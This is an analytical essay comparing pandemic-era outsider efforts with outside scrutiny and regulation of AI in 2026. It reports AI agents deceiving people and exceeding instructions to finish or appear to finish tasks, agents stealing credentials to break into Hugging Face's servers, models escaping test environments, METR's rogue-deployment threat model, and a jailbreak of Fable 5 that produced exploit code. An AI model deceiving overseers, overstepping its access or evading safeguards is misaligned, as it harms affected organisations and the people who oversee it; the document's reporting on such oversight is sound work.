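Once a company releases a model, anyone can pay to test it. METR and the research institute Epoch AI built a test called MirrorCode, in which a model must recreate a complex program without seeing the original code. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), current models can complete such tasks, including ones that would take a person weeks. Outsiders have less information about unreleased models. The public learned of one at Anthropic because a mathematician there presented work done with its help, and of others because employees talked to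 Mills. Outsiders might not know about any of these models if the first had been good at something that attracts less attention than mathematics and the employees had been more discreet.

Epoch AI also estimates how much computing power companies use to train their models. If a company doesn't disclose the figure, a researcher can sometimes estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the length of the training run and the share of their capacity that did useful work. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, running for 100 days at 40% of capacity, would carry out about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Like Hammerbacher's halving of specimens, this method uses a stated assumption to turn a public number into a more useful one. Satellite photographs and building permits help researchers estimate the size of data centres.

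But the size of a training run reveals little about what happened in it. A model's chain of thought, for example, is the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Safety researchers badly want to know whether a company trained this text to look sensible to a reader, because it might then no longer reveal what the model was doing. Satellite images can't show whether a company did this, so METR had to rely on the companies' statements that they had not done it intentionally.

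AI companies' internal use of their models is also hard to observe. METR has published a survey and economic modelling of how far AI is automating software work and AI research, which gives a rough idea of what is normal. But only the company has the logs showing how many agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) are running on its systems, what they are allowed to access and how often a person reviews their work.

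Records of accidents mix the two kinds of evidence. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm from AI systems, largely from the press, so it depends on somebody outside the company noticing. METR publishes its own collection of cases in which agents misbehaved, and rates each by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and how hard it tried to hide this. The cases come from cheating that METR saw in its own tests, private reports from companies, and public documents such as system cards, in which companies describe a new model's abilities and risks. Hugging Face had its own records and its own reasons to talk when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July, but there is no outside victim to report an agent that misuses its own company's computers.

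The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, grades AI developers on their safety practices, and in 2025 it gave none of them better than a C+. The grades resemble those the COVID Tracking Project gave states, but the incentives differ. A health department could often improve its grade by posting a table it already had and didn't mind sharing, whereas an AI company might have to reveal something it would much rather keep secret. An outside grader can also check whether a company has published a safety policy more easily than whether its staff follow it.

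### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The most ambitious attempt to get the rest is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read those models' full chains of thought. They also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly it was improving. METR investigated whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run by themselves without human knowledge or permission.

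METR divided the question into means, motive and opportunity. To judge the agents' abilities, it combined what the companies told it with standard tests and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own systems to working out how to mimic sunlight. So some of the facts it needed were not in anyone's files. The COVID volunteers' early mistake may be instructive here, because they had assumed that the institution must already have the facts.

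Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had taken an egregious step to gain long-term power. It concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made one that would survive a determined effort by the company to shut it down. METR expected this reassurance to weaken substantially within months.

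The Hugging Face break-in came about four months after the assessment period ended. The agents stole credentials and entered another company's servers to get information they needed for a task, which fits the pattern METR described and is some evidence that METR had understood the agents' behaviour correctly. The break-in also shows how quickly such a report goes out of date. The COVID Tracking Project published every afternoon, whereas METR's report covered the four weeks to 16 March and appeared two months later, when the companies may well have had newer models.

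METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information could appear in the public one. The company could remove details or have METR present them anonymously, and METR would mention a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response, but they had no right to approve the public report as a whole. This was an improvement on some earlier arrangements, in which METR had needed a company's approval to publish. Evaluators who work inside a company may have to accept other terms.

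Each company could also withdraw without explanation any time before it approved the use of its information. Four companies appear in the report, but readers can't tell whether a fifth began the process and left. METR disclosed this and subtler pressures. It depends on good relations with the companies, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR also says on its website that companies supply it with access and tokens, the units they use to measure and charge for model use.

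In 2020, the COVID Tracking Project's volunteers could give a state a bad letter grade and still copy its figures from the web. METR can't be as blunt with a company whose internal models it hopes to see again. As a result, the groups that rank AI companies work mostly without the private information, and METR, which has seen some of it, avoids ranking them. A reader commented beneath METR's summary, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That is probably right in ordinary months, but it goes a little too far, because a company under public suspicion may need an independent assessment quite badly, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in.

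METR stood by its conclusions despite the restrictions, and stated that, unless the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing else important to those conclusions. There is no obvious reason to doubt this. A more serious limit is that METR saw only what the companies chose to show it. The government auditors who investigated the CDC's failed test kits could read the agency's emails, but METR had no comparable power to search. Its statement that it knew of no power-seeking agents is therefore only as reliable as the companies' records and their willingness to share them. METR asked for clearer standards in future on what companies must disclose to an assessor.

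Outsiders can also review a company's own account of its risks, which takes less access. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger that its models might cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR released its original review and an updated one, explained how they differed, and expected Anthropic to make the revisions to the public report that the updated review anticipated. Readers can therefore follow the argument between the company and its reviewer, although the company still chooses the subject.

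### The dismissals at OpenAI

An outside assessor depends on people inside the company to answer its questions. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical contact. METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two of his safety team colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

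OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out, but did not give details (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the break-in (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

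Korbak said OpenAI told him, in conversation and not in writing, that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models open to monitoring, and the three researchers said in a joint letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Wang said OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her the access for recruiting and that its IT staff had not acted when she asked them to remove it.

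The letter also denied that the three had leaked to The Information, a news site that had reported concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. It expressed fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or narrowing what outside auditors could see.

Wang says the accusation against her had nothing to do with METR, so it would be too simple to say that OpenAI fired three people for talking to an auditor. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's version either, because the company has not said what information went where. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak, or it would be foolish to give anything sensitive to the staff who deal with assessors. But the remaining staff don't know what they are allowed to share, and even if OpenAI was right about every violation, a cautious employee may now say less when METR asks a question.

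OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported the 2024 firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Wang wrote that she and her colleagues were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out "under suspicious circumstances".

### Is the secrecy justified?

Some of this secrecy is plainly justified. A detailed account of how someone got past a model's safeguards could help others do the same before the company fixes the fault. A description of where a company stores its models and who can access them would help a thief. Each new assessor with access is another organisation that spies could break into, and a nonprofit is unlikely to defend itself as well as a company that has recently raised $81 billion.

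Commercial secrecy is harder to judge. A company that has spent heavily on a training method wants to stop rivals from copying it, which is mainly a private interest. But secrecy may also protect the public. If the method makes models much more capable, publishing it would let more developers, including less cautious ones, build dangerous systems. Anyone who worries about a race between AI companies should take this argument seriously, even though it's also very convenient for the company that is ahead.

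Secrecy may also encourage honesty inside the company. Engineers are more likely to write frankly about a failure if they don't expect the memo to become public. And a company that suffers for every incident it discloses has a reason to stop looking for incidents.

Companies keep much more secret than these arguments justify. A thief gains little from learning how many times in a quarter an agent exceeded its permissions, or what share of agents' work a person reviews. METR's report is the best evidence that a company can protect its training methods and still let an outsider tell the public something important. METR saw the companies' private material, let them remove what they wished, and still published a conclusion about the danger that it was willing to defend. A defender of secrecy might answer that the process worked because METR was careful and was the only assessor, and that the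 risk of leaks would grow with ten. That is a reason to limit who sees the raw material, but a weak reason to withhold summary figures.

Health departments faced a similar choice in 2020, and they published counts while keeping patients' names private. AI companies could publish counts of incidents in the same way, either by choice or because a law required it. But they might define "incident" inconsistently, a problem the COVID volunteers had with the word "case". One company might record an incident whenever an agent opens a file it shouldn't, and another only when damage results. A company that monitors its agents closely would also report more incidents than one that hardly checks, and so would seem more dangerous. It would need to publish how many agent tasks it had checked as well, because incident counts mean little without that total, just as Michigan's positive results meant little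 without its negative ones.

Small groups could do some of that work now without any company's permission. The COVID Tracking Project told states which figures to publish and how to define them while it was still counting by hand, and METR's ratings of overreach and deception could be a first draft of definitions for AI incidents. The companies would still have to supply the numbers, whereas in 2020 the volunteers could usually copy something from a state's website even if the state ignored their advice.

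## Permission and rules: pandemic testing and AI regulation

Scientists who wanted to test patients for the virus needed permission, unlike the volunteers who counted cases, and in 2020 it could arrive weeks or months after they were ready to start. Critics called this regulatory inertia, meaning that officials kept applying rules written for normal times. Critics who make the same complaint about AI usually mean that legislators have not written binding rules. A laboratory can ask for an exemption from a rule, or ignore it in an emergency, but a campaign group can't pass a law by itself.

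### The swabs in Seattle

The Seattle Flu Study began in autumn 2018 to detect epidemics earlier. Its staff collected nasal swabs from hospitals, kiosks in busy places and, by post, people at home, and tested them for up to 26 germs, according to *Impacts of human mobility on the citywide transmission dynamics*. When the coronavirus reached Washington State, the researchers already had swabs from people with coughs and fevers. Some were left over from routine clinical tests, according to *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington State*, and others came from people in the community who had enrolled in the study.

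Helen Chu, the infectious disease doctor who led the study, wanted to test the swabs for the new virus. But the participants had agreed only to research on influenza and similar illnesses, and the study's laboratory lacked the certification that federal rules require for reporting results to patients. In late February 2020 her team designed its own test and ran it on the samples anyway. The first positive came from a teenager who had not travelled and had no link to any known case.

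The team did have some permission. *The true heroes of COVID-19*, an opinion piece in The Hill by two management researchers, recounts that the study's institutional review board, which protects research participants, sided with Chu against the guidance of federal agencies. The board ruled that in a public health emergency it would be unethical not to test the samples and report the results. Its support made it much easier for Chu to defy the federal agencies.

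On 29 February the researchers sequenced the teenager's virus and immediately shared the results with local, state and national health agencies. *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington state* credits this with leading officials to emphasise testing people who had not travelled and to bring in social distancing quickly. On 11 March the governor restricted gatherings of more than 250 people.

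The researchers were describing the effects of their own work, and their second claim is weaker. Washington announced a death from COVID-19 on the same day as the sequencing, and an outbreak in a nursing home near Seattle was becoming public, so the governor would probably have acted soon anyway. The change in testing criteria is easier to credit to the study, because rules based on travel would have missed the teenager.

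The laboratory later had to stop testing, but it had already made its main contribution, because one positive result was enough to show that the virus was spreading locally. Breaking the rules would have worked far less well for a group trying to test thousands of patients every week, because regulators would have had plenty of time to stop it.

### SalivaDirect and the challenge trials

The Yale researchers who developed SalivaDirect, with early funding from Fast Grants, wanted other laboratories to test patients every week, so they needed the FDA's permission. Most COVID-19 tests at the time began by extracting the virus's genetic material from the sample, a slow step that used a lot of supplies. A study published in April 2020 had skipped this step with nasal swabs, and the Yale team tried the same with saliva.

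The first results were mixed. The team then added an enzyme called proteinase K and heated the sample to 95°C to switch the enzyme off, which made the test as sensitive as one with extraction. *Scalable solutions for global health* reports 94% positive agreement with a commercial swab test in hospital patients, meaning SalivaDirect would detect about 94 of every 100 infections that the swab test found.

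In *Saliva as a Reliable Sample Type for Mass SARS-CoV-2 Testing Strategies*, Wyllie, Vogels and colleagues (2021) blamed the difficulty of testing on a scarcity of authorized tests, high prices and worldwide supply problems. They therefore did without special collection tubes and checked the method with chemicals and machines from several manufacturers.

The team could do all this without the FDA, but laboratories could not offer the test to patients until the agency granted it an emergency use authorization on 15 August 2020, about four months after Fast Grants opened. The researchers spent much of that time developing and checking the method, so the whole period should not be counted as regulatory delay.

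*Evaluation of the Liberty16 Mobile Real Time PCR Device* describes SalivaDirect as unique among the FDA's emergency authorizations in offering laboratories a range of machines and chemicals, so a laboratory whose supplier ran out could switch to another. Yale shared the method instead of selling kits, and certified laboratories could ask to work under its authorization. The FDA's consent therefore gave a small university team access to a network of laboratories that it could never have built itself. Regulators had mostly been an obstacle in Seattle, but here they also gave the team much of its reach.

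Human challenge trials show how little an early start can achieve without that consent. Doctors in these trials deliberately infect healthy volunteers, and if they vaccinate some of them first, they can learn within weeks whether the vaccine works. The nonprofit 1Day Sooner formed in spring 2020 and signed up tens of thousands of willing people. It could find volunteers and argue for the trials by itself, but researchers also needed a specially manufactured dose of the virus, a secure isolation unit and ethical approval. Britain announced funding in October 2020, and the first trial was approved in February 2021. That trial infected young adults without testing a vaccine, and Britain had already been vaccinating people for more than two months, so it could not speed up the first vaccines. There was a medical reason to hesitate, since doctors in 2020 had no dependable treatment for a volunteer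 who became seriously ill.

### Washington restricts the strongest models

Outsiders responding to COVID-19 in 2020 nearly always wanted regulators to grant permission sooner, whereas many small AI safety groups want someone to have the authority to refuse it. In June 2026, the US government began to use such authority, though not in the way most of these groups had proposed.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks before their release. Newsday reported that developers take part voluntarily. The government gets 30 days, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The threshold for which models the order covers is classified.

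Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed mandatory export controls on two models Anthropic had just released. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5 was for a small number of organisations defending computer systems. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, the refusal training and filters that stop a model from answering some requests. The controls barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either one. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

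Researchers at Amazon used prompts to get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor failure, because several weaker models could find the same flaws and every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it used, so the officials who had Amazon's report could repeat the comparison.

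The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter. The filter blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for future models, according to *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

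The government treated OpenAI similarly, but less harshly. Officials asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first such request before a launch. OpenAI complied, and about 20 partners got the model on 26 June, but it objected to making the process permanent. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." After more government testing, the Commerce Department cleared a wider release for 9 July, as Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* reported.

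Both restrictions were shorter than the 25 days in February 2020 when the CDC's faulty test was the only one authorized. Anthropic's lasted 18 days and OpenAI's 13. A delay of a few weeks is also a small sacrifice if a model really could help attackers break into hospitals or power grids. It would be unfair to call this inertia, because the government moved faster than most small groups could have responded.

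But outsiders had less recourse than in 2020. A laboratory that wanted to offer a COVID-19 test could apply to the FDA, though many did not know this. A foreign safety researcher who lost access to Fable 5 had no application process to use, because the negotiation was between Anthropic and the government. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, objects less to the government's involvement than to criteria that outsiders cannot see. It contrasts the American order with the EU's AI Act, which gives European officials published powers to demand access. However, the Act's accompanying Code of Practice never defines the "appropriate access" that evaluators should get.

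Small groups can at least press for the criteria to be published. On 9 September, a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework behind his order (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

### Three sponsors in California

State laws give small groups a more ordinary way to influence AI regulation. In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made AI developers liable for some catastrophic harms, and set up a group of experts to advise him. State senator Scott Wiener then wrote SB 53, which drew on the experts' recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

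The law requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report their most serious safety incidents to the state, and bars them from punishing whistleblowers, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. It also creates CalCompute, a plan for public computing power that researchers and start-ups could use.

Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53: Encode (a youth-led nonprofit), the Secure AI Project, and Economic Security California Action. Outside sponsors in California commonly help draft bills and find votes for them. The official analysis for the California Assembly names all three groups, which is better evidence of influence than an organisation's own press release. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* identifies Encode as a main force behind a letter of support from more than 20 groups. Economic Security California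 Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) presents the law as the end of a "multi-year campaign" that the sponsors led with Wiener.

The campaigners had worked on the law for years, but that does not show that it would have failed without them. SB 1047 had the same senator and similar allies, and Newsom vetoed it. By 2025, the governor's own experts had supplied much of the policy, and the new bill required less of the companies. Anthropic supported it, and Meta called it "a positive step". The sponsors probably contributed most by keeping the issue under discussion after the veto and having people ready to work on a bill that the governor could sign.

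Companies influenced the text too. A September 2025 analysis for the California Assembly lists late changes that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm. Another change removed a requirement that companies publish their risk assessments of models they use only internally. Companies instead send summaries to the state's emergency services office, which keeps them confidential, so the public and most outside researchers won't see them. Some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's own staff are worried about these internal models.

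### How the compromise reached New York

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

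The original bill required companies to adopt safety plans before releasing a model, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. Under the final version, companies must still publish safety plans, but they no longer have to do so before release, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They must still report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days. The National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and that the penalties are lower than in the original. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, so the law could become stricter without another vote.

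There is less public evidence that any one small group shaped the New York law. The clearest influence was indirect. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* found that the amendments replaced much of the text with California's. Three groups that had helped to pass the California bill therefore also influenced New York's law, a large effect for organisations of their size. But New York also adopted California's concessions to industry, and its final law was weaker than the one its legislators had passed.

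California's lobbying disclosures show a company's total spending and the bills it lobbied on, but not how much it spent on each, so nobody can say exactly how much the industry spent against either bill. OpenAI hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento in 2024, according to KQED. Trade groups including the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that opponents were making their case mostly in Wiener's office, where they warned that the bill would create needless paperwork and expose trade secrets. OpenAI also wrote to Newsom asking him to accept certain federal or European commitments as compliance with the state's rules.

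The largest known sum went into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The legislature had already passed the bill, so the campaign could not have stopped that vote. But it could discourage other legislators from sponsoring similar bills, and small nonprofits can do little to protect them from such a campaign.

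Even the enacted laws may not last. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department could challenge the RAISE Act because Trump had ordered his administration to resist state rules on AI.

### The White House Accord

At the federal level, the companies have made promises instead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed in 2026 that their models had got out of test environments or into other organisations' systems. On 29 September, they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI), along with Google, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI.

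*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator should assess the controls, and an independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

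The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The text leaves room for later legislation, but the administration's new AI task force has the job of preventing "overregulation" (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*).

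The original text had no dates, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December. By the end of 2026, each is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then, according to the White House statement quoted by Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, published in The Jerusalem Post. These commitments remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

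The deadlines would let an auditor start work a month before the company has settled the standards the auditor is supposed to check. A careful auditor might use that month to argue for stricter standards, but the company chooses the auditor and could pick one who won't. The FDA's rules in 2020 often caused too much delay, but test makers could not choose the regulator that examined their tests.

Still, the accord helps small evaluators in a way that California's SB 53 does not. The law requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors, but not to hire any. Under the accord, six of the world's richest companies have said publicly that they will each hire one within weeks. Any company that fails to do so will face questions from journalists, even if it faces no legal penalty.

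### Writing the rules before anyone wants them

The incidents of 2026 gave politicians a reason to act that they lacked a year earlier. Some policy researchers had been preparing for such a moment. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, argued that political interest in AI safety will rise and fall, and that advocates should draft rules that have no chance of passing today so that officials can use them after an accident or a startling new AI ability. She also suggested making better arguments now and finding policies, such as crisis planning, that governments already have reasons to want.

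In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) recommended drafting international treaties before a crisis and agreeing in advance on what would trigger a response. They argued that a crisis shortens the time for decisions and weakens those who would normally block them, so governments take up whatever is ready. The Chernobyl disaster led to international norms on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new rules for banks. They also found that responses work best when they can build on existing institutions and expertise, and cited the disjointed global response to COVID-19 as a warning.

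The events of June fit the last part of this argument well. Officials responded to a report about one model's safeguards with export controls, which already existed and had legal force, rather than with anyone's proposal on AI safety. A rule about nationality was a clumsy response, since an American could exploit the flaw just as easily. To get a better response next time, advocates would need to get an agency the right powers in advance, which a small group can't do with a well-written paper alone.

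The accord is more encouraging for people who prepare, though only partly. Researchers and campaigners had recommended outside audits for years, and when the companies needed something to sign, they committed to audits, but the accord had no legal force. A crisis may bring a familiar idea into an agreement while the people with power remove whatever would burden them most, much as happened with the late amendments to SB 53.

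Counting on a crisis is also risky. It may be so severe that good rules afterwards would do little to make up for the harm, or so different from what people expected that their drafts don't fit. Companies can also prepare for it, with far more lawyers. 1Day Sooner had its argument and volunteers ready within months of the outbreak, when political attention was extremely high, but it still could not get a trial approved in time to affect the first vaccines.

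Preparation is most likely to help when someone has to write a text by a fixed date and hasn't yet done so. The six companies are in that position until 31 January 2027. A small group that already has workable definitions of an AI incident or an adequate audit could send them to the companies, the new auditors and the task force during December. None of the recipients would have to reply, but an official with a deadline may welcome a decent draft.

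## Advice to the public and to governments: masks, forecasts and AI warnings

Anyone can publish advice without a licence. In early 2020 several outsiders gave better advice about masks than the US government did, and anyone who believed them could start covering their face immediately. Outsiders who wanted governments to act had a harder time. People who warn about AI mostly want governments to act, so they face the same difficulty.

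### Home-made masks

In February 2020 the Surgeon General told Americans to stop buying masks, which was in line with international advice. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommended masks for health workers and people with symptoms, but not for everyone else. It feared that medical staff would run short, and that wearers would feel falsely safe or touch a contaminated mask. Officials did not always explain the supply problem. A European disease control official mentioned it in an interview for NPR's *Why There Are So Many Different Guidelines For Face Masks For The Public* (2020), but on its public website his agency said only that masks did not protect the wearer. The opposite view also had official support, since Hong Kong had called for masks in public on 24 January and mainland China on 31 January.

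Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist at the University of North Carolina, criticized the official message in The New York Times in March. According to UNC School of Information and Library Science's *Zeynep Tufekci*, she argued that the contradictory statements had made people distrust the authorities and may have encouraged hoarding. She wanted officials to tell the "full painful truth" about the shortage and ask people with stockpiles to give some to local medical workers. She had no medical training and expected the criticism to end her career as a public writer.

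In Czechia, Petr Ludwig, a writer best known for a book on procrastination, posted a video on 14 March arguing that people should wear masks to protect others, since they might be infected without knowing it (Harun Farocki Institut's *Masks4ALL*). A Facebook group for people sewing masks at home started the next day and had 24,000 members within two days (Medical Xpress' *Stitch in time*, 2020). On 18 March the government ordered everyone to cover their nose and mouth in public, although the shops had almost no masks to sell. People sewed masks for hospitals, firefighters and old people's homes, and left spare ones for strangers on "mask trees" (Radio Prague International's *Czechs embrace the face mask as a fashion item*).

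Ludwig's influence on the order is hard to judge. The order came four days after his video, but some towns had already made their own rules, and the Atlantic Council's *Strict measures—including compulsory face masks—help Czechs get grip on COVID-19* credits the government's own experts. The volunteers' contribution is clearer, because the government ordered more than ten million people to wear masks that it could not supply. Trnka notes that people sewed masks partly because they doubted the government could provide them.

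Ludwig and his allies then made an English video for a campaign called #masks4all. CzechInvest, a Czech state agency, reported that more than a million people had seen it. Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, led the American campaign and wrote a widely shared article in The Washington Post at the end of March. BetaList's *#Masks4All*, a promotional listing, claims that the article led President Trump and Anthony Fauci to comment publicly on homemade masks.

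When the CDC reversed its advice on 3 April, it cited new evidence about how the virus spread and told NPR about reports from Asia that cloth coverings could catch droplets. It didn't mention any campaigners. But according to Leland, a senior CDC scientist told The New York Times that Tufekci's criticism had been "the tipping point". Both accounts can be true, because evidence had been building since February and a public attack may have made further delay embarrassing. The evidence for Tufekci's influence is one insider's word, and there is little beyond the timing to show that #masks4all had an effect, though Kulveit and Leech (2022) thought in *How we failed* that the campaign had probably brought forward mask wearing in Western countries by weeks.

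People still disagree about whether the advice was right. *Mask wearing in community settings reduces SARS-CoV-2 transmission* (Leech, Rogers-Smith and colleagues, 2022) compared about 20 million survey responses with case numbers in 92 regions. It estimated that mask wearing reduced transmission by 19% in the average region between May and September 2020. If everyone had worn masks most of the time, the reduction would have been about 25% (plausible range 6% to 43%). People who wore masks may also have been careful in other ways, which the researchers could only partly account for.

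In *Evidence of Face Masks and Masking Policies for the Prevention of SARS-CoV-2*, Crespo, Shifflett and colleagues (2025) found that 61 of 79 real-world studies favoured masks or mask rules. Only three of the 79 were randomised trials, and the count gives weak and strong studies equal weight. An opposing review, *Masking for COVID-19 and other respiratory viral infections*, concluded that randomised trials had shown no benefit, except possibly for hospital workers who wore high-grade masks continuously. That seems too strong, since a large trial in Bangladeshi villages found 8.6% fewer symptomatic infections, although it had flaws. Cloth masks probably helped somewhat, and they cost so little that even a modest benefit was worth having.

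Leech and colleagues also found that most people who took up masks did so before their government required it. In the countries with early survey data, 64% of people were already wearing masks on the day the rule began, and 75% were three weeks later. Persuading the public directly could therefore increase mask-wearing a good deal without a change in the law.

### Epidemic Forecasting

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, left that work for a year to help with the pandemic. He expected epidemic modellers to serve prestigious clients such as the CDC and the British government, leaving most other countries with little help. He also expected them to base their models on confirmed case counts, which missed most infections, and to present the results in ways ministers couldn't use. After trying for about two weeks to persuade better-placed people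 to act, he recruited colleagues and friends and started Epidemic Forecasting. His account, *What we tried*, is the main source for what the project did.

The group asked people with good forecasting records to estimate how many people were actually infected in a few countries. It used simple models to extend those estimates to the rest of the world, then put the results into a larger epidemic model. Visitors to its website could choose a mild or strong response and see what might happen in their country. These scenarios were more useful to a minister than a single prediction, which depends on a guess about what the minister will do.

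The group soon received more requests than it could handle. It advised several regional governments in Pakistan and joined a modelling consortium run by Africa's public health agency, but turned away the health ministry of a country with more than 100 million people. It also advised a large vaccine manufacturer on where infections would be common enough to test a vaccine quickly. Kulveit concedes that the advice made little difference, because COVID-19 was common almost everywhere.

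Its best documented work estimated the effects of individual restrictions. *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* (Brauner, Mindermann et al., 2020) studied 41 countries between January and May 2020. The paper used cases and deaths to infer the reproduction number, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic shrinks when this number is below 1. The paper then examined how the number changed as countries introduced different restrictions at different times.

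| Restriction | Estimated reduction in the reproduction number | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gatherings limited to 1,000 people | 23% | 0 to 40% |
| Gatherings limited to 100 people | 34% | 12 to 52% |
| Gatherings limited to 10 people | 42% | 17 to 60% |
| Some high-risk businesses closed | 18% | −8 to 40% |
| Most nonessential businesses closed | 27% | −3 to 49% |
| Schools and universities both closed | 38% | 16 to 54% |
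| Stay-at-home order, added to all the others | 13% | −5 to 31% |

Without restrictions, the average reproduction number was 3.3. If a country closed its schools, universities and high-risk businesses and limited gatherings to 10 people, the middle estimates give a reproduction number of 3.3 × 0.62 × 0.82 × 0.58, or about 0.97. The epidemic would then slowly shrink without a stay-at-home order. That was valuable to know because such orders are among the harshest measures a government can impose. However, the intervals are wide, and the study could not separate the effects of closing schools and closing universities because most countries closed both at about the same time.

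Science published the paper in December 2020, when Europe was well into its second wave. An earlier version had been public for months and included a survey of how much people minded each restriction, comparing, for example, two weeks without bars with two months of compulsory masks. A government could have used the survey to weigh the burden of each restriction against its benefits. The journal acted as a gatekeeper when its reviewers objected to the method, and the group removed the survey to get the paper published, although it was probably the part a cabinet would have wanted most. Kulveit and Leech acknowledged that they had produced this analysis in under three weeks and that it had weaknesses.

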